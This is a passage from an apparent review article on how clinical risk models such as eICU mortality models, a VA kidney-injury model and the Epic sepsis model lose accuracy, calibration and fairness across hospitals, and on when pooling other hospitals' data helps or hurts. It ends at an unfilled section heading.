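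Singh and colleagues' sepsis data came from a 2019 competition in which models' scores dropped substantially at a third hospital system whose data the entrants had never seen. The drop was larger for models that used missingness in elaborate ways than for those that used simple flags or none. The models differed in many other respects, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 82 eICU hospitals and distinguishes changes in the share of patients missing a measurement from changes in the model's errors among those patients. Its method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes (death, survival, both or neither) that should contain the true one 90% of the time. The method sets the cutoff for including an outcome separately for patients with and without one measurement,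 either urine output or bicarbonate, whose availability varied most between hospitals.

With a logistic regression model, this cut the average worst deviation from the 90% target from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points when all test hospitals were combined, but by only about 0.45 points when each hospital was measured separately. In the combined figures, hospitals where the sets contained the truth too often canceled out hospitals where they did so too rarely. These differences would be expected if a missing measurement means different things at different hospitals, though small numbers at some hospitals would add to the scatter.

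### Codes, treatment and the recorded outcome

Two hospitals that run the same test may store it differently. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* (2020) tested a model for kidney injury at six sites. All six used different sets of codes for the injectable antibiotic vancomycin, and only the training site's codes gave a signal strong enough for the model to detect. In the model's input, it would look as if few patients at the other sites received the drug. This looks like covariate shift, but it comes from the difference in codes. Differences between devices add concept shift, as in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example.

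Treatment also varies widely. *Center effect in intubation risk in critically ill immunocompromised patients* (2019) examined patients with weakened immune systems and failing lungs in 17 intensive care units. The share who were intubated (put on a ventilator through a breathing tube) ranged from 29% to 80% across units. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the median odds ratio between units was about 1.5. This means that for similar patients in two randomly chosen units, the odds of intubation would typically be about 1.5 times as high in the unit that intubated more.

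Differences in treatment change the risk associated with a warning sign. Suppose that patients who arrive with low blood oxygen have a 30% risk of death if doctors wait and a 20% risk if they ventilate promptly. A model trained where doctors ventilate promptly will predict 20%, which is 10 percentage points too low at a hospital where they wait. The model has correctly learned the risk under one hospital's care, and the patient's first blood results would not reveal the error.

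The last step is recording what happened. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* (2025) notes that a doctor at one hospital may choose a very specific billing code for a twin pregnancy, while a doctor at another may not. It adds that diagnoses based on tissue samples, such as cancer, tend to be more accurate than those based on behavior, such as schizophrenia. Death records vary too, because a hospital that discharges dying patients to hospices records fewer deaths in hospital. If staff overlook cases at random, the recorded risk falls by the same proportion for everyone, which resembles prevalence shift. Overlooking cases more often in some kinds of patient than in others causes concept shift.

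### The argument that models should fail elsewhere

Lasko, Strobl and Stead argued in a 2024 perspective article that developers should expect probabilistic clinical models to do worse at a new site, however carefully the models are trained. They count the same hospital at a later date as a new site. In an early example, a 1961 model that diagnosed disease from symptoms failed on outside data, and researchers who then compared three sites ran into the same problem.

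Their argument starts from the fact that a model's only information about a hospital is its data, so any failure at a new hospital must come from a difference between the training data and the data where doctors use the model. Some of these differences are the developer's fault, but others are inherent. Disease follows a chain of causes and effects, such as a blocked artery that kills heart muscle and causes chest pain, and the immediate links in that chain should be much the same everywhere. But a chart records only observations, and staff at each hospital decide which to make, when, and with what instruments. A model that predicts from these observations therefore learns patterns that reflect both the hospital's habits and the biology, and it cannot separate the two. Deleting every predictor that depends on the hospital would not help, because that would remove nearly all of them.

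Researchers have proposed splitting the model in two. A "process model", trained separately at each hospital, would infer the patient's underlying condition from the local records, and a "disease model" shared by all hospitals would predict from that condition. They know of no full implementation for health records. The nearest evidence is a system for eye scans, which made the wrong decision about specialist referral in 5.5% of cases on its original type of scanner and 46% on another. When its developers retrained only the part that converts a scan into a map of tissue layers, the error rate on the second scanner fell to 3%. Experts can see tissue layers and label them for training, but nobody can label the true condition of an intensive care patient so directly.

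### Which causes can a developer remove?

Lasko and colleagues list several avoidable errors. A model can overfit, learning chance patterns in its training data, or it can learn from information that will not exist when the model is used. Developers can also apply it to the wrong question, as happened with a 1997 model of death from pneumonia. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model was accurate for patients who received usual hospital care, but researchers wanted to know who could safely go home, and for that purpose its predictions for patients with asthma were dangerously wrong.

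Differences in definitions and codes can also be removed, with effort. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* (2021) reports that a model of labor transferred successfully between two hospitals once its developers accounted for differences in how staff recorded labor progress.

Differences in case mix are hard to remove. Researchers can reweight the training records to resemble the new hospital's patients, but this corrects only for characteristics in the record. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025) found that models generally did worse away from the hospital that trained them, and that reweighting helped little. Adding four measures of social and economic status left the results largely unchanged. Differences in patient characteristics (covariate shift) were therefore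 probably not the main cause of the worse performance, but the study does not show whether care, coding or something else was.

Model developers cannot control decisions about admission, testing and treatment. Only the hospitals could make these decisions uniform, and the decisions also change over time. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of ciclosporin, a predictor in a model of bloodstream infection. Doctors rarely ordered it after 2017, so a missing value, which had been informative, became the norm.

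Lasko and colleagues argue persuasively that some shift is unavoidable, but they acknowledge that they know of no experiment measuring how much failure comes from inherent rather than avoidable causes. Their argument also doesn't establish how large the drop in performance will be. Singh and colleagues' whole-stay result shows that a pattern caused by hospital habits can still be useful at another hospital.

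### When patient group and hospital overlap

US hospitals treat different mixes of patients, partly for historical reasons, so differences in testing and treatment can affect some groups more than others. Many hospitals refused Black patients until after 1966, when Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, gave the government funding it could withhold from hospitals that did so, as *Segregated Patterns of Hospital Care Delivery and Health Outcomes* (2023) recounts. In 2019, 12% of hospitals still accounted for half of all hospital stays by Black Medicare patients, according to *Upstream Factors Associated With Hospitalization in Black- and Minority-Serving Hospitals* (Holaday, Kung and colleagues, 2026).

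Where people live explains only part of why hospitals have different patients. *Measuring Local-Area Racial Segregation for Medicare Hospital Admissions* (Akré, Chyn and colleagues, 2024) compared the patients at each of 1,991 hospitals with all hospitalized Medicare patients living within a 30-minute drive. At 79.4% of the hospitals, the share of Black patients differed significantly from that in the surrounding area. At East Orange General Hospital in New Jersey, 88% of patients were Black, compared with 14% in the area.

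The 79.4% makes the differences look larger than they are, because hospitals have so many patients that even small differences are statistically significant. A more informative figure is the share of patients who would have to switch hospitals for every hospital to match its area. It was 21% in Detroit, 20% in Newark and 16% in Chicago, but below 5% in most regions. The results also depend on the area chosen. At Alton Memorial Hospital in Illinois, the Black share of patients was 28 percentage points below that of its 30-minute area but less than one point below that of its 15-minute area.

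Holaday and colleagues followed 8,735 Medicare patients and classed a hospital as Black-serving if it was in the top tenth nationally for Black patients or had more than twice the regional share of Black patients. These hospitals received 43.1% of the Black patients' stays and 9.8% of the White patients' stays. They also tend to have less money and equipment. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (2022) notes that they are less likely to have a cardiac catheterization laboratory, where doctors open blocked heart arteries. Differences in treatment between hospitals therefore appear in the data as differences between racial groups.

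When a model does worse for Black patients, it may be predicting less well for them than for White patients in the same hospital, or it may be predicting badly for everyone at the hospitals Black patients more often attend. Suppose that patients with a certain record have a 10% risk of death at most hospitals and 15% at Black-serving ones, whatever their race, and that the record is equally common everywhere. Using Holaday and colleagues' proportions for where Black and White patients are treated, the average risk is 12.2% for Black patients and 10.5% for White patients. A model that uses neither race nor hospital will predict about 10.7% for everyone. That is 1.5 points too low for Black patients on average, although within any one hospital the model is equally wrong for both races.

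Adding race as a predictor would correct the averages but create a new error, because the model would be using race as a proxy for the hospital. Black patients at the other hospitals would get a predicted risk of 12.2% when their actual risk is 10%, and White patients at Black-serving hospitals would get 10.5% when theirs is 15%.

Separating the two explanations requires patients of both groups in the same hospital. Comparing different hospitals is not enough. *Beyond the Training Distribution* reports that, in eICU, hospital 199 has a typical age profile but more Caucasian patients than usual, while hospital 208 is about average in both. Comparing them would reduce the influence of age, but the effect of race could not be separated from that of other differences between the hospitals. Holaday and colleagues' figures suggest that comparisons within hospitals are often possible, since White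 patients made up 59% of those in the Black-serving hospitals and 57% of Black patients went to other hospitals. They also cite earlier research in which racial differences in outcomes were smaller or not significant within Black-serving hospitals. However, those studies measured patient outcomes, not model performance, and a model can predict equally well for two groups with different outcomes.

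## How much do accuracy and fairness change between hospitals?

A model used at another hospital usually ranks patients by risk slightly worse than it did where it was trained, and occasionally much worse. Its predicted risks tend to lose more accuracy than its ranking. Changes in fairness are harder to measure because one hospital may see only a few deaths in a minority group, so chance alone can produce a wide gap in measured performance between groups.

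### Ten hospitals tested on one another

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained a logistic regression model at each of ten eICU hospitals and tested it at the other nine. They chose the hospitals with the most stays and drew 1,631 stays from each, the number available at the smallest of the ten, so that differences in size would not affect the results. They repeated the sampling, training and testing 100 times. Each model predicted death in hospital from age, whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and the worst values of 12 vital signs and laboratory tests in the first 24 hours.

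The median AUROC at the new hospital was 0.801, with an interquartile range of 0.778 to 0.832. The median drop from the score on held-out patients at the training hospital was 0.018. This is ordinary, since SAPS II, the older severity score that supplied the predictors, lost 0.02 when its developers first tested it on new patients. The spread is more worrying, because AUROC fell by 0.065 or more in a quarter of the results and rose by 0.032 or more in another quarter. Models trained at hospital 73, which has the most stays and an unusually low death rate, lost a median of 0.087.

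Calibration was worse. The *calibration slope* is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The median slope was 0.853, so if a model puts one patient's odds of death at ten times another's, the true ratio is only about seven. The median fall in slope between a model's own hospital and the others was 0.074, so a good part of the shortfall was probably already present at the model's own hospital. Each model learned from roughly 100 deaths, which is few for 14 predictors, and small samples produce this kind of overconfidence.

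Patient data differed significantly between every pair of the ten hospitals, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with how much performance a model lost when it was moved from one hospital to the other.

### How much of the fairness gap is chance?

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara also compared false negative rates between a minority group of African American, Hispanic and Asian patients and a majority group of everyone else. They flagged any patient whose predicted risk exceeded the test hospital's death rate. The median absolute gap between the groups was 9.3 percentage points. Some models missed a larger share of deaths in the minority group, and others missed a larger share in the majority group. Hospital 338 had by far the most unusual gaps, but only 74 minority stays. At a typical death rate, about five of those stays would end in death, so one more missed death would raise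 the group's false negative rate by about 20 percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the study with four US regions in place of ten hospitals, drawing 5,000 stays from each.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays drawn from each | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| Median AUROC | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Median calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Median gap in false negative rate | 0.093 | 0.040 |
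| Middle half of the gaps | 0.046 to 0.168 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

They concluded that pooling hospitals improved accuracy and calibration but did not remove the disparities between groups. But the regional models had three times as many records as the hospital models, and they were both trained and tested on a mixture of hospitals. Any of these three differences could have improved the slope, and the study design cannot separate their effects.

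The second half is weaker than it looks, because even a perfectly fair model would show gaps in samples of this size. Suppose 6.6% of patients die, 16% of those who die belong to the minority group (its approximate share of eICU stays), and a model misses a quarter of deaths in both groups. A sample of 1,631 stays would then contain about 17 minority deaths. Chance alone would produce a median gap of about 0.08, with the middle half of gaps running from about 0.04 to 0.13. With 5,000 stays and about 53 minority deaths, the median would be about 0.04 and the middle half would run from 0.02 to 0.075, which is almost identical to the regional results.

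The gap between hospitals was only a little wider than expected by chance, and the gap between regions was no wider than chance would explain. Noise of this size would hide a real difference of three or four points, so these results don't prove that the models were fair, and we can't tell from the study whether pooling left disparities in place.

Two of the regional comparisons appear to offer weaker evidence than their reported p-value of 0.00001 suggests. In the West, the share of deaths that models from the Midwest missed was 6.4 percentage points higher among minority patients than among majority patients. For models from the Northeast, the gap was 8.1 points. Both 95% intervals include zero, running from −7.7 to 17.4 and from −3.8 to 19.7. The p-value, which is for the gaps being above zero, appears to come from a test that treats the 100 random draws as independent, although all of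 them come from the same patients. More draws would lower such a p-value without adding any deaths to the data.

The advice to check patient groups separately is still sound, because a model's AUROC at a new hospital was a poor guide to its gap between groups there. But these checks need data on many more deaths per group than most single hospitals have.

### A kidney model trained on mostly male veterans

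Sex is easier to study than ethnicity because most hospitals treat many women and many men. The Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, which treat former members of the US military, are an exception. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI company, published a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained it on VA patients, 94% of whom were men.

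In *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a version of this model from decision trees, using the records of 278,813 patients at 118 VA hospitals. They tested it on VA patients whose records were not used to build it and on patients at the University of Michigan, where women accounted for half of the 165,359 stays.

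For kidney injury of any severity, the model did slightly better at Michigan (an AUROC of 0.847) than at the VA (0.820). But for injury of at least moderate severity, the AUROC fell from 0.774 at the VA to 0.655 at Michigan, a drop that a hospital checking only the first figure would have missed. The AUROC for any injury also varied across the VA's own hospitals, from 0.615 to 0.985, though some of them had few patients.

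The difference between the sexes was largest for severe injury. Cao and colleagues then trained the model further on a fifth of the Michigan stays, which added ten decision trees to the original 160.

| AUROC for severe kidney injury | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model at the VA | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.128 |
| Original model at Michigan | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.064 |
| Updated model at Michigan | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.030 |
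| Updated model at the VA | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.138 |

The update halved the gap at Michigan but slightly widened it at the VA. The researchers reasoned that if the original model did worse for women simply because it was trained on too few of them, training on thousands more should have helped everywhere. They next asked whether the two groups of women differed. VA women were more often Black and much less often had heart failure than Michigan women. The researchers drew a sample of Michigan women that matched the VA women in average age, the share who were White, and rates of kidney disease and heart failure. The updated model scored 0.856 for this sample, the same as for Michigan women in general and far above its score for women at the VA.

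The measured mix of patients therefore does not explain the loss, and the setting is the better explanation. Cao and colleagues suspect differences in how VA hospitals care for women. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao more cautiously calls the result evidence that patient characteristics were not the only cause.

The experiment does not fully rule out the sex mix as a cause of the gap. If the two settings differ as much as the researchers think, Michigan women are a poor substitute for VA women, and training on many more VA women might still have closed the gap at the VA. The VA score of 0.711 also probably depends on only about 20 women with severe injury, since 94 women in the whole VA dataset developed it and the test set held a fifth of the patients.

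Later kidney models have not shown the same problem. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) trained intensive care models on one sex and tested them on the other, and found no loss in performance after correcting for how common kidney injury was in each group. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both women and men. Both papers studied intensive care, where staff monitor everyone closely, whereas most of the VA and Michigan patients were on ordinary wards.

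### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often buy a model rather than build one. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues tested it at nine hospitals in one network, on more than 800,000 admissions from 2020 to 2022 (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2023). Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers (*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, 2026).

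| Hospital | Admissions | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from its own tests at three sites. The model scored below 0.76 at all nine hospitals, and at hospital A it did little better than chance.

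The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses at once, and more patients with cancer. A high sepsis rate does not lower the AUROC by itself, so patients with and without sepsis must have looked more alike at those hospitals. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people, and they suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

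Nine hospitals are too few to separate the three traits, and the link between sepsis rate and AUROC depends heavily on hospitals A and B. The correlation is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but only −0.21 without those two. Performance was much worse at hospital H, which had an average sepsis rate, than at hospital E, where sepsis was more common.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the systems, the researchers found the alarm threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each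 one.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one in every system, and its AUROC varied less between systems. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. The model again did better where sepsis was less common. Thresholds varied the most, and they matter more to doctors than AUROC does. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

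All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the differences remained even after local adjustment. Wong and colleagues could not say how the model would perform without it. They also checked performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it followed each group's sepsis rate with no major departures.

Hospital rankings can also depend on whether researchers score a model per visit or per prediction. The AUROCs in the table count each visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues scored every prediction against whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay, Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and OHSU's from 0.85 to 0.79, which reversed their order. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for the same model in a separate group of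 31,951 hospital stays, with an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

Counting by visit may make the model look better at some hospitals than at others. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and the median patient received 93 scores at Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth. A patient without sepsis who stays for days has many more chances to cross the threshold at least once. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that one locally trained model's performance also varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. A difference between two hospitals is therefore hard to interpret unless both used the same definition and the same way of counting, as the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study did.

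### A model that largely held up

Models do not always perform much worse when the patients change. *Machine Learning for Dynamic and Short-Term Prediction of Preeclampsia* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 58,839 pregnancies at three New York hospitals. Preeclampsia is a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy and is more common among Black women than White women. The researchers trained a model at Weill Cornell, where 7% of patients were Black and 17% Asian. They applied it unchanged at Lower Manhattan Hospital, where 42% were Asian, and at Brooklyn Methodist Hospital, where 23% were Black.

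At 34 weeks of pregnancy, the model predicted preeclampsia in the next two weeks with an AUROC of 0.866 at Weill Cornell, 0.834 at Lower Manhattan and 0.808 at Brooklyn Methodist. The researchers describe this as stable, and they found no substantial fairness concerns when they split the patients by age and race. The AUROC changed more with the timing of the prediction than with the hospital, falling to 0.756 at Weill Cornell at 38 weeks.

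"Stable" overstates the Brooklyn result, because a loss of 0.058 is about three times the median loss between the eICU hospitals. In a different setup, predicting one week ahead at 36 weeks, the AUROC fell from 0.883 at Weill Cornell to 0.778 at Brooklyn. The model remained useful at all three hospitals, but it did not work equally well at each.

Blood pressure probably explains why the model stayed as accurate as it did at other hospitals. It was by far the strongest predictor, and staff at any hospital check it in nearly every pregnant patient. A version that used only blood pressure, up to 32 weeks, performed similarly at all three hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.797 at Weill Cornell, 0.810 at Lower Manhattan and 0.780 at Brooklyn. The full model, which added blood tests and the patient's history, scored 0.863, 0.833 and 0.806. The added information raised the AUROC by 0.066 at Weill Cornell,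 where the model was trained, but by only about 0.025 at the other two. This fits the idea that hospitals differ more in their testing habits than in basic measurements, although differences between the patients could produce the same pattern.

The study shows that a model can still work when the ethnic mix of patients changes. But all three hospitals also belong to one health system, NewYork-Presbyterian, so the study is only a mild test of how a model handles a change in setting.

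### Across cities and countries

Accuracy may fall more when a tool moves to a new city or country. Chen, Li and Lin's 2026 review of AI tools already in clinical use covers 171 studies, many of which compared the tools with clinicians. According to Evans's newsletter summary of the review, the tools were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3% in tests in the country or city where developers had built the tool. Elsewhere, the tools scored 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

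Evans interprets the 8.8-point gap as the accuracy a model loses as soon as its patients change, but the comparison can't show this because the two sets of studies tested different tools on different tasks. The clinicians' scores give Evans's reading some support. They fell by only one point, so the cases elsewhere were probably not much harder in general. Even so, a gap between two groups of studies is weaker evidence than testing one model in two places, as the kidney and preeclampsia studies did. The non-significant difference between the tools and the clinicians elsewhere also doesn't show that they were equally good.

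## Does adding more hospitals' data make a model better and fairer?

Training on data from several hospitals tends to make a model more reliable at hospitals outside the training data. A hospital that already has several thousand records gains little from adding other hospitals' data, and its model sometimes gets worse. The effect on fairness is mostly unknown, because the largest studies don't report results by patient group and the smaller ones have too few patients in each group.

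### Random error and a changed mix

More records reduce random error, the part of a model's mistakes that comes from chance in which patients were in the training data. Records from another hospital also change the mix from which the model learns. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe this second effect with a *divergence*, written δ, a number that is zero when two datasets have the same distribution and grows as they differ. Suppose a hospital wants a model for its own patients. It has n₁ records and adds another hospital's until the total is n. In the simplest case,

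δ(training, target) = (n₁/n) δ(own, target) + (1 − n₁/n) δ(added, target)

so the training set's divergence is the average of the two sources' divergences, weighted by their numbers of records.

In an invented example of the trade-off, the hospital's own records match its future patients exactly (a divergence of 0), random error is 60/n, and the model's total error is random error plus divergence. Hospital X has a divergence of 0.02 from the target, and hospital Y has a divergence of 0.10.

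| Training records | Random error | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 own | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 1,500 own + 1,500 from X | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 1,500 own + 1,500 from Y | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 500 own | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 500 own + 1,500 from Y | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.105 |

Hospital Y's records harm a hospital that has 1,500 of its own but help one that has only 500.

Shen and colleagues point out that real divergences do not average exactly as the formula assumes. For the family of measures they use, the formula gives an upper limit. Suppose the target population and the original data are both 50% women, and the added hospital's patients are 90% women. An equal mix of original and added records is then 70% women. The chi-squared divergence, one of these measures, is 0.64 for the added hospital and 0.16 for the mix, half of what the formula predicts. Adding the same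 number of records from a hospital with 10% women would bring the mix back to 50% and the divergence to zero, so two unsuitable hospitals can offset each other.

Greater divergence also does not necessarily mean greater error. Shen and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem in which a model's error on the target is at most its training error, plus the divergence, plus a term for how well any single model could fit both populations. A larger divergence raises this limit, but the actual error may stay well below it. The theory explains how extra data could do harm, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

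### Adding one hospital at a time in eICU

Shen and colleagues used patients' first 24 hours of records to predict death in the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. They trained one model on 1,500 stays from a hospital and another on those stays plus the stays of one of the other 11, then tested both on 400 of the first hospital's patients. In their lead example, hospital 443 has used up its own records, and whether adding another hospital's data improves its model depends on which hospital it chooses.

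Adding another hospital's data helped at some of the 12 hospitals and hurt at others. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At hospital 73, a model trained only on hospital 199's records had an AUROC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own. Only 1.9% of hospital 73's patients died, so 1,500 of its stays include about 28 deaths, and a model may learn more from a hospital with more deaths. Most of these hospitals have 20 to 40 deaths in a test set of 400, so a change as small as 0.01 means little, even when averaged over repeated runs.

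Trying every combination of partner hospitals would take too long, so Shen and colleagues looked for a rule that picks good partners in advance. They train a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, using both the predictors and the outcome. Its average score is near 0.5 when the hospitals are so similar that it does little better than guessing, and near 1 when it nearly always succeeds. The rule is to add the hospitals with the lowest scores.

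The score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates had weaker correlations, none of them significant. Scores calculated from 50 records correlated at 0.955 with scores from 2,000, so two hospitals could compare small samples before negotiating a full exchange.

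At hospital 199, a logistic regression model trained only on that hospital's data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the others left it at 0.842. The pattern at hospital 443 was similar, although a neural network there improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

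These are only two test cases, and the rule chose the same three partners (hospitals 458, 167 and 300) for both. Hospitals 73 and 252 were among the three worst for both. The results overlapped even though hospital 443 has more African American patients than usual and hospital 199 has more Caucasian patients. The score may therefore partly measure how typical a hospital's records are, rather than how well they suit a particular partner.

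The answer also depends on which patients the model is for. In a separate test on census data, Shen and colleagues predicted income from 4,000 South Dakota records and then added 12,000 from California. Logistic regression became 2.5 percentage points less accurate for South Dakotans, but its accuracy on a mix of people from both states rose from 76.8% to 78.4%.

### What happens to patient groups

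Shen and colleagues also measured the accuracy gap between the racial groups for which the model did best and worst. At hospital 443, adding the three most similar hospitals cut the gap from 0.329 to 0.050. At hospital 199, adding its three most similar hospitals widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448. The researchers suspect small samples are the cause. This is consistent with the worst group's accuracy at hospital 443, which rose from 0.583 to 0.833, as it would if the model made 7 and then 10 correct predictions for 12 patients.

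Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this in 12 large eICU hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 records from one hospital, added up to 1,000 from another, and compared this with adding 1,000 more from the same hospital. At hospital 458, every added hospital improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every one reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, added data improved accuracy overall and for White patients but sometimes significantly reduced it for Black and "Other" patients, even when the data came from hospital 420 itself.

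They then tested three ways of choosing a hospital to help a particular group: the one with the highest share of that group, the one with the most patients from it, and the one whose patients from that group were most similar by Shen and colleagues' score. None of the three reliably predicted whether accuracy for the group would improve, including the similarity score, which had helped somewhat with overall AUROC.

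Accuracy for minority groups varied with the difference between the share of a group's patients whom the model flagged and the share who died. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if the model flags more patients than died, the excess must be errors. Combining added data with recalibration, which adjusts the finished model's predicted risks, gave the best results.

Some of the study's results could also be due to chance. Black patients make up between 1% and 53% of patients at these hospitals, so a test set of 400 would include between about 4 and 212 of them. Accuracy is also a poor measure when 5% to 10% of patients die, because a model that predicts no deaths is right at least 90% of the time. The failure of the three rules is good evidence against relying on them, but it does not show that a group's share of the training data never matters.

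### When a model learns to recognize the hospital

Some of the clearest evidence that adding a second hospital's data can make a model worse comes from chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one neural network on one hospital's images and another on those plus a second hospital's, then tested both on new images from both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and reported the lowest accuracy among the four, called *worst-group accuracy*. Adding the second hospital's images lowered it in 47 of 108 combinations (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. When the total number of training images was held constant, the share rose to 51%.

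Their explanation starts with how common each disease is in each collection. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of MIMIC images and 1.3% of NIH images. X-rays also contain traces of where they were taken, such as scanner characteristics. A network trained on both collections can therefore reduce its errors by recognizing the hospital and raising its estimate of pneumonia for every MIMIC image. It then misses more of the pneumonia at NIH and wrongly flags more healthy MIMIC patients.

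In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups that the shortcut favors and fell for those that it misleads, which supports this account. The networks also had the information needed to use the shortcut. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from a disease-detecting network's internal representation of an image, even when the network had not trained on that hospital. Another network could tell MIMIC and a second collection apart from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

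The damage tended to be greater when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one. Compton and colleagues removed healthy patients' images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. In the 47 harmful cases, balancing the data this way beat the unbalanced mixture 45 times, but it beat training on a single hospital's data only 33 times. In 26 of the 61 combinations where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the model worse, probably because it threw data away.

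The added data can be far more lopsided than this. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a model trained on one set of screening mammograms, and then on that set plus only abnormal cases from outside collections. Adding cases from one collection lowered the AUROC on the original screening population from 0.737 to 0.644 or 0.640, depending on the collection, and adding cases from both lowered it to 0.620.

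A drop in worst-group accuracy does not always mean the model is faulty. If the disease is more common at one hospital, a patient there may be at higher risk than a patient elsewhere with the same image or record. In the earlier example, patients with high lactate had an 18% risk of death at one hospital and 46% at another. A model that correctly used this difference and raised an alarm above 30% risk would flag all of these patients at the second hospital and none at the first, including those who would die. Using the hospital as a shortcut is clearly harmful when the model relies on it instead of signs of the disease, when outcome rates change, or when doctors use the model at a new hospital.

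This could carry over to health records, because hospitals leave signatures in their drug codes and testing habits, and death rates varied more than threefold among the 49 eICU hospitals that Tertulino and colleagues studied. Some developers consider telling the model which hospital a record comes from. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which presents a set of models that predict antibiotic resistance, compared training on pooled data from four sites with and without a hospital indicator. The released models leave the indicator out, which also lets them work at hospitals outside the four.

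The size of the effect is harder to judge in models trained on patient records, so the 43% figure should not be applied to them. Most record studies report AUROC separately for each hospital, so they could miss the kind of harm that Compton and colleagues found. If a model raises the predicted odds of death by the same factor for every patient at one hospital, the ranking of those patients does not change, and neither does the hospital's AUROC. A model that uses a dozen vital signs also has less information that could identify the hospital than one that uses every code and test order.

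### Three health systems and twelve outcomes

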